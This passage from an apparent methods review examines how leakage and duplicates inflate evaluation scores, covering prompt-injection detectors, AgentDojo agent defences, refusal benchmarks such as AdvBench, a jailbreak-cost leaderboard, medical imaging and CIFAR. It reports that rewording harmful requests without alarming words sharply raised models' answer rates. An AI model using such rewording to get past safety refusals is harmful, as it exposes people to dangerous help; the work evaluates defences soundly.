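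Shire and Kim selected the public prompts for their subject matter, so the 31% reflects harder material as well as a new source, and it does not estimate the rate of false alarms in ordinary use. The detector caught at least 96% of each of the six kinds of attack in the benchmark, so unfamiliar kinds of attack were not the main difficulty. The results also give a limited measure of how templates affect a score. About a quarter of the test prompts were paraphrases written by a language model, and the detector's F1 was 0.997 on those and 0.983 on the rest. The paraphrases raised the overall F1 by only about half a point.

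### When the held-out dataset has relatives

Holding out one dataset can also leave some of its test examples in the training data. About 10.5% of the prompts in Fomin's collection, all of them harmless, have an exact copy in another dataset, so some test prompts remained in training. The problem is worse in deepfake datasets, which contain videos with digitally altered faces, because many of them reuse the same people and genuine videos.

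Collins, Li and Nguyen (2026), in *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection*, studied ways of combining four existing detectors across 22 datasets. The simplest takes a fixed weighted average of their scores. A more flexible method, feature fusion, trains a new classifier on the detectors' internal features. Feature fusion appeared to perform better by 2.57 AUC points when the researchers held out one manipulation (a technique for faking a face) at a time. Unlike a stricter test, this one leaves the dataset's genuine videos and other fakes in training, and it averages the results over manipulations rather than over families of related datasets.

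Collins and colleagues varied the two separately. The table shows the advantage of feature fusion in AUC points, with the number of statistically significant comparisons out of 12 in brackets.

| Held out of training | Results averaged over families | Results averaged over manipulations |
|---|---|---|
| A whole family of datasets | +0.21 (0 of 12) | −0.45 (0 of 12) |
| One manipulation | +2.17 (12 of 12) | +2.57 (12 of 12) |

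Changing the training data moved the result by two to three points, while changing the averaging moved it by less than one, so the apparent advantage came from the data left in the training set. The 12 comparisons combine four sets of detectors with three random starting points and all use the same videos, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 12 separate experiments would be.

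Feature fusion's lead shrank from 3.71 points with random splits to 1.19 with one dataset held out and 0.28 with a whole family of datasets held out. Only the 0.28-point lead was not significant. Families were also hard to define. Collins and colleagues at first treated one dataset as unrelated to the Celeb-DF series, then discovered that the two shared 48 genuine videos.

These figures measure one method's lead over another, so they don't show how much leakage raised either method's score. With only 12 families, a single run could miss a true advantage of about two points, so feature fusion may still be slightly better. The evidence that leakage inflated its lead is much stronger than the evidence that it has no lead.

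### The missing experiment on agent defences

The nearest equivalent for a defence trained on a crossed agent suite comes from *The Agent Knew* (2026), which describes a classifier that uses an agent's internal state to predict whether a tool call follows an injected instruction. The researchers divided AgentDojo by user task, with 29 tasks for development and 68 for confirmation. When they fitted the classifier on some development tasks and scored it on others, it separated injected calls from other calls to the same tool with an AUC of 0.92 on the model Gemma-4 and 0.94 on the model gpt-oss. When they held out whole attacker goals instead, the AUCs were 0.995 and 0.93.

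The classifier thus did about as well on new goals as on new tasks, or better, which is evidence against it having memorised the goals. But each of these tests used new items from only one of the two lists. To measure inflation, the researchers would also need the score from a random split of the same pairs.

Classifiers of this kind could also take a shortcut by learning which conversations tend to contain attacks. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, also builds its runs by combining user tasks, attacker tasks and templates. To guard against this shortcut, it scores five test cases for each injection, all at the same moment of the same task.

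No published study appears to have trained a defence on an agent suite with and without the test goals and compared the results on the same cases. This experiment would not need new data. In AgentDojo's Workspace suite, a researcher could set aside four of the 14 goals and test the defence on the 80 pairs that combine them with 20 of the 40 tasks. One version of the defence would train on 320 pairs with the other ten goals, plus the 80 pairs that combine the four test goals with the remaining 20 tasks. The other version would train on all 400 pairs with the other ten goals. Both versions would train on 400 pairs and be tested on the same 80, so any consistent difference would come from training on the four test goals.

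Four goals are too few for a precise answer, so the researcher would have to repeat the procedure with other goals held out. The PIGuard results suggest a second experiment that holds out the attack wording, because a defence that recognised only AgentDojo's standard message would do equally well in both versions.

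## Whether repeated requests shift a safety score

Many safety tests are simpler than AgentDojo. The tester sends a model a list of harmful requests and reports the share it answers. These requests aren't made by crossing two lists, but many still repeat one another, and two papers seem to disagree about how this affects the results. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, write that duplicates mean safety evaluations "can be inflated". Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, write that duplication doesn't shift an average "in expectation" and only makes its margin of error too narrow.

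Golchin and Wetter examined AdvBench's 520 requests and the 200 in the standard HarmBench set. They used a language model to turn each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. At a cutoff of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's requests had a near-identical partner. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of 520 GSM8K school maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% of its requests having a partner at 0.85, against 3.5% of 200 maths problems.

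Jin and colleagues checked 200 questions about hazardous biology and chemistry for redundancy by measuring the overlap between the eight-character strings in each pair of questions. At a cutoff of 0.80, they found 38 redundant questions, all from one source on laboratory protocols, which leaves 162. They conclude that a margin of error based on 200 independent questions is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{200/162} = 1.11$.

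### What the score averages over

Suppose a test contains 60 copies of one harmful request, which the model always refuses, and 40 other harmful requests, all with different aims, of which it answers 10. The prompt-weighted failure rate counts every prompt equally, so it is 10 out of 100, or 10%. The intent-weighted rate counts each distinct harmful aim once, so it is 10 out of 41, or 24%. The usual 95% margin around the prompt-weighted rate is about ±6 points, giving a range of 4% to 16%, which excludes the intent-weighted rate.

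If the designers had instead copied one of the requests that the model answers, the prompt-weighted rate would have been 69% and the intent-weighted rate still 24%. Now let them pick the request to copy at random from the 41. The expected prompt-weighted rate is

$$\frac{31}{41}\times 10\% + \frac{10}{41}\times 69\% \approx 24\%$$

In this sense, Jin and colleagues are right that repetition doesn't shift the average, although the score from any one version of the test would be far off. Golchin and Wetter's concern applies if designers tend to repeat the requests that models refuse most readily. The prompt-weighted rate would then, on average, underestimate the rate across distinct intents, and a wider margin of error would not correct that bias.

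Medical statisticians face the same choice when a trial assigns whole hospitals to a treatment. Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, distinguish an average over patients from an average over hospitals. When they re-analysed a published trial, the odds ratio ranged from 1.38 to 1.83 depending on which effect they estimated, and only the higher figure was statistically significant.

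Unequal group sizes also complicate the mixed models that NIST's statisticians favour. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* notes that such models can give biased estimates of both averages when results depend on group size. This problem affects sets like AdvBench but not fully crossed tests.

The prompt-weighted rate is better if the test repeats requests about as often as real users do. AdvBench's repeats have no such basis in real use. *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language model generated AdvBench's requests and that more than 20 of them concern bombs, some in nearly the same words. That number reflects what the model tends to generate more than how often users ask about bombs.

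Tseng and colleagues wrote 630 questions by hand and required each to be distinct from the others about the same crime. Among requests about political campaigns, the highest similarity was 0.71 in their set and 0.98 in AdvBench. But they wrote between 4 and 20 questions for each of 76 types of crime, so some types still count up to five times as much as others. A tester who wants to know how many types of crime a model will assist with would first have to average the results within each type.

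### Repetition that made models look worse

Jin and colleagues' results show that repeated requests shift the safety score. For each of 12 models, they calculated the percentage of questions that produced no harmful content, either because the model refused or the reply was empty. A higher percentage is safer. They then recalculated it, dividing each question's weight by the size of its group of near-duplicates. The table shows the seven models with the highest percentages.

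| Model | Every question counts equally | Every group counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.0 | 28.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.0 | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.0 | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 4.5 | 5.6 |

The share rose for 11 of the 12 models and stayed at zero for the other, so repetition had made those 11 look less safe. Claude Opus 4.5's increase from 23.0% (46 of 200 questions) to 28.4% (46 of 162) is consistent with it declining only one-off questions and answering all 48 that had near-duplicates. The same holds for eight other models. Those 48 questions concern laboratory protocols, which may look more like ordinary science than the rest of the set does.

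Claude Opus 4.5's shift of 5.4 points is almost as large as the usual 95% margin for 200 independent questions, about ±5.8. The ranking of the models didn't change, and the average severity of the answers they gave moved by less than 0.8 points on a 100-point scale. Group size was related to whether the models answered but hardly at all to how harmful their answers were.

The factor of 1.11 is also probably too small. An effective sample size of 162 is right for an average that counts each group once. In the plain average, a group of 12 near-duplicates has 12 times the weight of a single question. If $m_k$ is the number of questions in group $k$ and near-duplicates always give the same result, the effective sample size is

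$$\frac{(\sum_k m_k)^2}{\sum_k m_k^2} = \frac{200^2}{486} \approx 82$$

The margin would then be too narrow by a factor of about 1.56. For the plain average, 1.11 would be right only if the correlation between near-duplicates were about 0.16.

### How much repetition could hide in AdvBench

Golchin and Wetter never compare a model's score with and without the duplicates, but their results limit how much safer the duplicates could have made a model look. Before testing ten models, they grouped requests at a cutoff of 0.90 and kept one at random from each group, which left 207 AdvBench requests and all 200 from HarmBench. The models answered an average of 3.9% of the 207. Since the rate on the full set can't be below zero, the duplicates could have lowered the average by at most about four points, apart from chance in which requests were kept. The limit is higher for Grok 4, which answered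 17.9%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered none of the 207, so the duplicates could not have lowered their rates.

When Golchin and Wetter rewrote the same 207 requests without their alarming words, the average rose to 87.5%. Duplicates can't explain any of that rise because both figures come from the reduced set. The rewriting also changed the setting of some requests, and GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Still, the 84-point rise, compared with a possible four points from duplicates, suggests that AdvBench's blunt wording makes models look safer by much more than its repetition does.

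### How the cutoff determines the number of duplicates

The share of AdvBench requests that count as duplicates falls from about 89% at a cutoff of 0.85 to about 11% at 0.99. The share of duplicates also rises with sample size, since each item has more chances of a match. At a cutoff of 0.85, about 6% of the maths problems had a match in the sample of 520, compared with 3.5% in the sample of 200.

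Requests with different intents can still score as highly similar. Tseng and colleagues found that AdvBench requests average 12 words, so an opening like "Write a tutorial on how to" can make up half of one. Golchin and Wetter chose their similarity model partly to reduce the effect of such openings. But maths problems are usually longer and rarely begin alike, so the comparison with them may still exaggerate how often AdvBench repeats an intent.

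*CREDENCE* (2026) measured this effect on factual claims extracted from text. Lowering the cutoff to 0.80 raised the share of claims flagged as duplicates by 10 to 11 percentage points, but many of the additional matches were distinct claims that used the same vocabulary. The designers of *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, removed any query with a similarity of at least 0.85 to one they had already accepted, which left 368. A manual review then found near-duplicates that the cutoff had missed, along with some mislabelled non-English queries, and cut the set to 322. A cutoff that works for one similarity model and one kind of text may therefore be too strict or too loose for another, so designers need to read some of the pairs on either side of it.

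Cleaning a test set can also change its difficulty. The automated system in *SafetyFlow* (2025) removes similar prompts, but it also favors difficult ones when it limits the size of the benchmark. If a model did worse on the cleaned set, the reason might be the harder prompts rather than the removal of duplicates.

### Copies that get different answers

Golchin and Wetter treat one response per group as enough to judge a model's robustness to that intent, which is safe only if copies nearly always get the same response. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes about 10,000 borderline prompts built to expose cases where a model refuses one wording and accepts another with almost the same meaning. Even identical requests can get different responses. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when responses were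 checked only for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when a language model judged them and an estimated 42% in an informal manual review.

Stronger models seem more consistent. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent each of 360 harmful requests ten times, without trying to get around the model's safeguards. They counted a request as answered if at least one of the ten replies was harmful. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. For the first three models, sending each request once would have given a tester nearly as much information as sending it ten times.

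Repeated requests affect the score more when refusals are unreliable. If a model has an independent 1% chance of answering a request each time, it has a 45% chance of answering at least one of 60 copies. A test that counts an intent as failed after any harmful reply will therefore make the model look worse on the intents with the most copies. To compare intents fairly, the tester has to give each the same number of attempts.

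### Attacks assembled from the same parts

The attacks in the *AI Security Leaderboard* also include near-duplicates. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, launched the leaderboard in July 2026 with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Timm and colleagues assembled 1,500 candidate jailbreaks from 67 reusable parts, 1,000 at random and 500 with an expert's guidance. They then estimated how much an attacker trying candidates in random order would have to spend to find one that works on at least 75% of harmful requests in a subject area. A higher cost means a more robust model.

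Their correction starts from the overlap between two candidates $u$ and $v$. If $P^*(v)$ is the set of parts in candidate $v$, leaving out any part that every candidate contains, the overlap is

$$\rho_{uv} = \frac{|P^*(u)\cap P^*(v)|}{|P^*(u)\cup P^*(v)|}$$

or the number of parts the two have in common divided by the number of different parts in the pair. Each candidate also has a weight $w_v$, the estimated chance that it passes both a short screening test and a longer confirmation test. Timm and colleagues calculate an effective number of successful candidates twice, without and with the overlap:

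$$N_{\text{ind}} = \frac{(\sum_v w_v)^2}{\sum_v w_v^2} \qquad\qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_v w_v)^2}{\sum_{u,v} w_u w_v \rho_{uv}}$$

The adjusted cost is the estimated cost multiplied by $N_{\text{ind}}/N_{\text{eff}}$. Suppose four candidates work equally well and all others fail. Each of the four has three parts, and any two share two of their four distinct parts, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Then $N_{\text{ind}}$ is 4, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 16/10 = 1.6, and the cost rises by a factor of 2.5. This factor is Kish's design effect with the overlap in place of the intraclass correlation. Failed candidates have a weight of zero, so adding more doesn't change the factor.

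The correction thus changes the score itself, in the model's favour. Timm and colleagues reason that ten variants of one technique expose a single weakness, whereas ten different techniques expose ten. But this reasoning doesn't fit the attacker they describe. If 15 of the 1,500 candidates work, about one random pick in 100 will succeed, whether or not the 15 are alike. The correction makes more sense if the pool represents a wider range of techniques that attackers might use. Even then, overlap is only a proxy for the correlation between results. Two candidates that share half their parts might always succeed together or hardly ever do so.

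No candidate met the 75% standard against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For these models, Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to state with 95% confidence that finding a working candidate would cost at least $14,200 in each subject area. The rule assumes independent trials, and combinations of 67 parts are not independent, so the true lower limit is probably less. If the candidates were equivalent to only a third as many independent trials, the limit would be about $4,700. That is still far above the $102 to $581 estimated for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the four areas where a candidate did work, so there would be a gap between the two pairs of models even if the independence assumption were off by a large amount.

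## How much leakage raised accuracy in medical imaging

Medical researchers measure the effect of leakage by training one network twice on the same collection of scans and comparing the two scores. In one run, each patient's images are all in either the training set or the test set, and in the other they are spread across both. This kind of experiment is still missing for agent defences.

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the brain is a three-dimensional block of data, which many programs process as a stack of flat images called slices. Neighbouring slices are about a millimetre apart and show almost the same anatomy, and every slice is labelled with the patient's diagnosis. A patient-level split puts all of a person's slices in either training or test, while a slice-level split assigns each slice at random. If each person contributes eight slices and a fifth of all slices go into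 the test set, then for each test slice, on average between five and six of the same person's other seven slices are in training. The chance that none of them are is about 1 in 80,000, so practically every patient in the test set also appears in the training set.

### Brain scans split both ways

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how leakage affects accuracy. They took 100 people with Alzheimer's disease and 100 healthy people from each of two public collections, OASIS and ADNI. They also used 100 people newly diagnosed with Parkinson's disease and 100 healthy people from a third collection, PPMI, and 17 of each from a clinic in Versilia, Italy. To study the effect of dataset size, they drew ten sets of 34 people from the OASIS group. From each scan they kept the eight slices with the most varied grey levels.

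They tested three image-recognition networks, all trained beforehand on other images. Two were VGG16 networks, one with only its last layers retrained on the scans and one with every layer retrained. The third was ResNet-18, also fully retrained. The table gives the average percentage of test slices that the three networks classified correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Dataset | People | Patient-level split | Slice-level split | Gain for each network (points) |
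|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS (Alzheimer's) | 200 | 67.0 | 96.7 | 28 to 31 |
| ADNI (Alzheimer's) | 200 | 68.4 | 95.8 | 25 to 29 |
| PPMI (Parkinson's) | 200 | 47.7 | 94.8 | 46 to 48 |
| OASIS, small sets | 34 | 55.4 | 99.2 | 41 to 45 |
| Versilia (Parkinson's) | 34 | 49.4 | 95.5 | 41 to 55 |

For Parkinson's disease, the networks learned nothing that carried over to new patients, yet a slice-level split made them look about 95% accurate.

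Yagis and colleagues conclude that leakage is especially serious in small datasets. Their results suggest that size matters mainly because a network learns less about the disease from fewer people. When the OASIS set shrank from 200 people to 34, the average gain from leakage rose by 14 points, about 12 of them because patient-level accuracy fell. The slice-level score was already close to its ceiling. For Parkinson's disease, patient-level accuracy was at chance in both the large and small sets, and the gain was nearly the same.

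Hon and Khan had reported 96.25% accuracy on the same 200 people from OASIS, and the code released with their paper splits the data by slice. With similar VGG16 networks, Yagis and colleagues got up to 97% with a slice-level split and 66% with a patient-level one. They also list eight other studies of Alzheimer's disease or milder impairment that clearly had leakage. Including Hon and Khan's, the nine studies report accuracies from 90% to 99.9%.

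A network that overfitted less would probably have gained less from the leak. The three networks fitted their training slices almost perfectly in most runs but did much worse on new patients, and Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that they did little to correct this. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who used data from 666 people in ADNI and reported 79% accuracy with a patient-level split and 100% with a slice-level split, a gain of 21 points.

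### The shuffled-label control

The fall from 97% to 67% could have causes other than memorisation. New patients may be harder to classify, and a slice-level split trains the network on slices from all 200 people, rather than the 160 or so that a patient-level split leaves for training. To separate these explanations from memorisation, Yagis and colleagues randomly assigned each of the 200 people from OASIS a made-up diagnosis and used it to label all eight of that person's slices, whether they were in the training or test set.

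The label could now be predicted from an image only by identifying the person. With a patient-level split, the three networks scored between 49% and 53%, as expected with nothing to learn. With a slice-level split, they scored between 94% and 96%.

Neither innocent explanation can account for this result, which makes it decisive evidence of leakage. Because the diagnoses are fictitious, new patients can't be harder to diagnose, and extra training patients can't teach the network signs of a disease that the labels don't reflect. The network can reach 95% only by recognising the person and recalling the label. Some other fault in the data or the code is unlikely to have revealed the labels, because accuracy was at chance with the patient-level split.

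With real diagnoses, the slice-level average was 96.7%, less than two points above the 94.8% with false ones. Some correct answers on real diagnoses may still have come from signs of disease, since the networks could do better than chance on new Alzheimer's patients. But a slice-level score in the mid-nineties isn't evidence that the networks detected those signs, because they can reach it without them.

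The control would also work on a crossed test set. A developer could randomly label each instruction "attack" or "harmless", keep that label in every pair containing the instruction, and train a detector on a random split of the pairs. Any score clearly above 50% would have to come from recognising instructions, so the developer would know how much memorisation the split allows.

### Retinal scans and hearts

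Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to make three-dimensional scans of tissue such as the retina, and programs usually read these as stacks of flat images too. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, trained a small network on three public OCT datasets. They repeated the training 50 times for each kind of split they made themselves. The table gives accuracy in percent. It has an extra column for the retinal dataset named after its creator, Kermany, because that dataset comes already split into training and test images.

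| Dataset | Patient-level split | Image-level split | Split supplied with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue, 45 people | 93.5 | 97.8 | none |
| Retina (Srinivasan), 45 people | 60.3 | 89.9 | none |
| Retina (Kermany), version 2 | 66.9 | 77.0 | 91.1 |
| Retina (Kermany), version 3 | 67.1 | 73.8 | 70.4 |

Kermany's dataset had more than 14,500 downloads when Tampu and colleagues wrote their paper. In version 2, 92% of the 968 test images came from people who also had images in the training set, while version 3 had no such overlap. A researcher who used this network with version 2 as supplied would have reported an accuracy 24 points higher than the network achieved on new patients.

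Patient overlap alone doesn't seem to explain all of that, because random image-level splits of version 2 also mix patients and added only ten points. Tampu and colleagues attribute the rest to nearly identical images on both sides of the supplied split. They found examples by eye but did not count them. The supplied test images may also have been somewhat easier, but the supplied split of version 3, which has no patient overlap, was only about three points above the patient-level average.

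Other published results on this dataset are hard to reconcile with these figures. Other researchers have reported 96% to 99% on version 3, where patient overlap can't have helped, and one group reported 98.5% after dividing version 2 by patient. Stronger networks may do well without leakage, in which case the results from Tampu and colleagues' small network overstate how much leakage raises accuracy. But Tampu and colleagues reached only 70% on version 3 with the same network design for which another team had reported about 96%, so design alone doesn't explain the difference. They question whether all the published high scores are genuine.

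Tampu and colleagues also tried a random-label check, but the results were inconclusive. The strongest sign of leakage, for version 2 as supplied, had a p-value of 0.071. As they describe it, they randomised the training labels but scored the network against the true diagnoses. A network that recognised a patient would return that patient's random label, which would match the true diagnosis only by chance, so the check could miss the leakage. Yagis and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each person the same false label in the training and test sets.

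Glavaški and Velicki (2022), in *More slices, less truth*, tested more directly whether a network can recognise patients. They used heart MRI from 45 people in four groups, two with heart failure, one with thickened heart muscle and one healthy. The network misclassified 2.1% of images when tested on a random tenth of them, but 46.8% when tested on people who were not in the training data. When the task was to tell men from women, the error rose from 1.0% to 16.0%.

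The size of these gaps is very uncertain because the separate-patient test sets held only one person from each class, which meant four people for the disease test and two for the sex test. A single unusual heart could therefore move the result by many percentage points. The third task gives better evidence. Glavaški and Velicki asked the network which of the 45 people an image showed, and it was wrong only 1.5% of the time. A program that identified the person this way and looked up the diagnosis would be wrong at most 1.5% of the time, slightly less often than the network was when it classified disease. In the badly misclassified images that the researchers inspected, the areas that most influenced the network's answer lay around the heart, not in it.

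### When the source doesn't settle the answer

A patient's identity is so useful in these studies because it completely determines the diagnosis. That is probably not true in *MalariaNet* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2026), which used 27,558 photographs of single blood cells, half of them infected with malaria parasites, from about 200 microscope slides. Cells from one slide share a stain, lighting and focus, so a network may recognise the slide. But an infected person also has many healthy cells, so recognising the slide doesn't reveal whether a given cell is infected.

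The effect was correspondingly small. Their main network was 97.1% accurate when they divided the cells at random and 95.6% accurate when they kept all cells from a slide on the same side of the split. The 1.5-point difference is within the variation they would expect from repeating the experiment with other random divisions. All eight networks they tried did worse with slides kept apart, by 0.25 to 1.45 points, but these results are not independent because all the networks used the same cells and slides.

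Shared slides also affected the margin of error. For the main network, treating test cells as independent gave a 95% margin of ±0.6 points. Resampling whole slides widened it to ±1.2 points in two of the three random divisions and ±3.3 in the third. In this dataset, the loss of precision could be larger than the inflation in accuracy.

Even an inflation of one or two points can change which design looks best and make unsupported improvements look real. With a random split, Hou and colleagues' tiny network seemed to match MobileNetV2, which is about 100 times larger, at 97.1% against 96.9%. With slides kept apart, it trailed by almost a point. Four components of the network each seemed to add between 0.4 and 0.8 points under the random split, but none made a detectable difference under the stricter one. One variant's apparent accuracy gain on images from another laboratory fell from 7.0 points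 to 1.8, with an uncertainty of about 5.5 points.

### Near-duplicates in a merged collection

Public datasets of brain scans, chest scans or skin lesion photographs can share material, as the deepfake datasets do. A collection merged from several of them may therefore contain two copies of the same image, one in the training set and one in the test set.

In *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined BRISC2025, a collection of 6,000 brain MRI slices from several public sources. Each slice shows one of three kinds of tumour or none, and the collection comes divided into 5,000 training and 1,000 test images. After removing 50 exact copies, they reduced each remaining image to a 64-bit code that records its coarse pattern of light and dark. They linked any two images that had the same label and viewing angle and whose codes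 differed by at most six bits. Of the 4,955 remaining training images, 1,174 (24%) were linked to a test image, either directly or through a chain of other images.

Huang and colleagues kept the training size constant, because a smaller training set can lower accuracy by itself. Comparing training on all 4,955 images with training on the 3,781 left after screening would have had the same weakness as Dietrich's drug comparison. Each screened training set had about 3,000 images, and its contaminated version had the same number, with about 1,140 of the originals swapped for near-duplicates of test images. They matched the swaps by tumour type and viewing angle, left the test set unchanged, and repeated the procedure with five random starting points.

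Accuracy was 96.5% with the screened sets and 2.6 points higher (95% interval 2.1 to 3.2) with the contaminated ones. The share of meningiomas (tumours of the brain's lining) that the network identified correctly rose by 7.5 points. The network also outlined each tumour, but the score for how well the whole outline matched an expert's rose by only one point. Near-duplicates thus seem to have helped the network classify tumours much more than locate them.

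Near-duplicates made up about 38% of the size-matched contaminated sets, compared with 24% of the original release, so the 2.6 points can't be used to correct scores that others have reported on BRISC2025. The collection also doesn't record where each image came from. The swaps may have brought in more images from the same hospitals or scanners as the test set, which could have raised accuracy even without near-duplicates.

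### The size of the effect by type of overlap

A network that is already 96.5% accurate can gain at most 3.5 points, so comparing its gain of 2.6 points with the 30 or more that Yagis and colleagues found makes the effect of the overlap look too small. The share of errors that disappears when the overlap is present is a fairer comparison.

| What training and test shared | Source | Accuracy without overlap (%) | Accuracy with overlap (%) | Errors removed |
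|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, heart | Glavaški and Velicki | 53.2 | 97.9 | 96% |
| Patients, brain (OASIS, 200 people) | Yagis and colleagues | 67.0 | 96.7 | 90% |
| Patients, retina (Srinivasan) | Tampu and colleagues | 60.3 | 89.9 | 75% |
| Patients, breast tissue | Tampu and colleagues | 93.5 | 97.8 | 66% |
| Patients, retina (Kermany 2, image-level split) | Tampu and colleagues | 66.9 | 77.0 | 31% |
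| Patients and near-identical images, retina (Kermany 2, as supplied) | Tampu and colleagues | 66.9 | 91.1 | 73% |
| Near-duplicates, brain tumours | Huang and colleagues | 96.5 | 99.1 | 75% |
| Slides, blood cells | Hou and colleagues | 95.6 | 97.1 | 33% |

By this measure, near-duplicates raised accuracy about as much as shared patients did in the smaller retinal dataset. They may have raised it more, because the screened brain-tumour sets probably still shared patients with the test set.

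The effect of patient overlap alone ranges from 31% to 96%, so the type of overlap is not enough to predict the size of the effect. A small network can memorise the patients more easily in Srinivasan's retinal dataset, which has about 70 images for each of 45 people, than in Kermany's, which has about 20 for each of more than 5,000. A crossed agent suite is closer to Srinivasan's dataset because it has a few goals that each occur many times.

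### Leakage in published studies

In *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, Young, Gates and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 studies to find out how common leakage is. They rated the risk of leakage as low in 27 studies, which confirmed that no person's data was in both the training and test sets. The risk was unclear in 11 studies and high in six. Reported accuracy averaged 78.5% in the low-risk group, 91.3% in the unclear group and 97.1% in the high-risk group.

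Leakage would produce this pattern, but the studies being compared also differ in their patients, kinds of data and networks. The high-risk group includes studies with other faults, such as having no separate test set, so the 19-point difference between the extremes doesn't measure the effect of patient overlap alone. That difference is smaller than the gains Yagis and colleagues found with networks whose patient-level accuracy was well below the low-risk average.

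Only two of the 44 studies met all three of the review's criteria: keeping training and test patients separate, testing on an independent dataset, and accounting for differences such as age, sex and scanner. Most of the failures were unrelated to the split, since only seven studies used an independent dataset and only eight fully accounted for such differences. Young and colleagues also report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but the evidence of improvement is weak because the earlier figure represents two of only three studies.

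### When patient identifiers are missing

Researchers can split a dataset by patient only if it records which patient each image came from. BRISC2025 doesn't record this, and neither does a popular collection of 6,400 brain slices labelled by stage of dementia. Deenadayalan, Shantharajah and Ramu (2026), in *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification*, reported 95.94% accuracy on that collection with a slice-level split and called the figure an upper bound. To measure the overlap, they shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels and found the closest training image to each of the 960 test slices. 91% of the test slices had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, while all of them had one at a threshold of 0.95 and none did at 0.999.

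A high match rate doesn't show that the matching images come from the same person, because different people's brains also look alike at that size. When Huang and colleagues applied their own rule to another collection, divided strictly by patient, 60% of test slices still had a near-duplicate in the training set. A match rate is therefore hard to interpret without a comparable figure from data with known patients.

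Removing the look-alikes doesn't solve the problem either, because most slices from the same patient don't look alike enough to be caught. In a dataset with known patients, Huang and colleagues' rule found only 5.8% of the pairs of slices that came from the same person. Allowing ten differing bits instead of six raised this to 14%, but most of the pairs it flagged came from different people. Huang and colleagues therefore don't claim that the screened accuracy is free of leakage, or that 2.6 points is the least that leakage could have added.

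The shuffled-label control does not help here, because it requires giving all of a patient's slices the same false label. If a researcher shuffled the labels slice by slice, one patient's slices would have conflicting labels, and a network that recognised the patient perfectly would still score at chance.

Slice-level accuracy is only an upper bound on patient-level accuracy, and the bound can be very loose. In the experiments by Yagis and colleagues, slice-level accuracies were between 93% and 99%, while patient-level accuracies were between 43% and 70%. The 96% reported by Deenadayalan and colleagues has a further weakness. When they retrained their network three times on the same split, accuracy averaged only 45%, less than they would have scored by always answering "no dementia". All three runs had the same overlap between training and test data, so something other than the overlap must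 explain the gap between 45% and 96%.

Testing on a different collection avoids shared patients but introduces other differences. The network that Huang and colleagues trained on screened BRISC2025 data correctly classified only 42% of 1,612 tumour slices from three other public collections. Those collections used different image preparation and label definitions, so the fall from 96.5% can't be attributed to leakage alone. The researchers would need patient identifiers for the original images to separate the effect of leakage from the effect of these differences.

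## Whether duplicates changed results in image recognition and language understanding

Most of the medical studies tested a single network with and without overlap, which shows how much overlap raised its accuracy but not whether overlap changed which system scored highest. Image and language researchers have tested many systems on the same overlapping data, so their results help answer both questions.

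### Duplicates in CIFAR

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and sorted into 10 or 100 classes. Both come from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million pictures gathered through search engines, so one copy of a picture could easily end up in the training set and another in the test set. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) used a trained network to find the closest training image for each test image. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, until 20 in a row were clearly different. They found that 286 CIFAR-10 test images and 891 CIFAR-100 test images had a duplicate in the training set. Most duplicates were the same shot with a change of colour, position or scale.

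A network called ResNet-110 got none of the CIFAR-10 duplicates wrong and only 2.9% of the CIFAR-100 ones, against 5.3% and 26.1% on the full test sets. How much this raises the overall score depends on how common the duplicates are. If a share $s$ of test items has a counterpart in training, and the system's accuracy is $r$ on those repeated items and $n$ on the new ones, its score is

$$S = n + s\,b \qquad\text{with}\qquad b = r - n$$

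where $b$ is the benefit of having met an item before. For ResNet-110, $s\,b$ comes to about 0.15 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100.

Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images and tested six networks on the original and cleaned test sets. Error rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. ResNet-110's error rose by 0.51 and 3.19 points, more than the formula allows. The replacements must have been harder than the pictures that stayed, because ResNet-110 got roughly 16% of the new CIFAR-10 pictures wrong but only 5.4% of the original ones without a duplicate. Losing the easy duplicates therefore explains less than a third of ResNet-110's increase in error on CIFAR-10 and about 70% on CIFAR-100.

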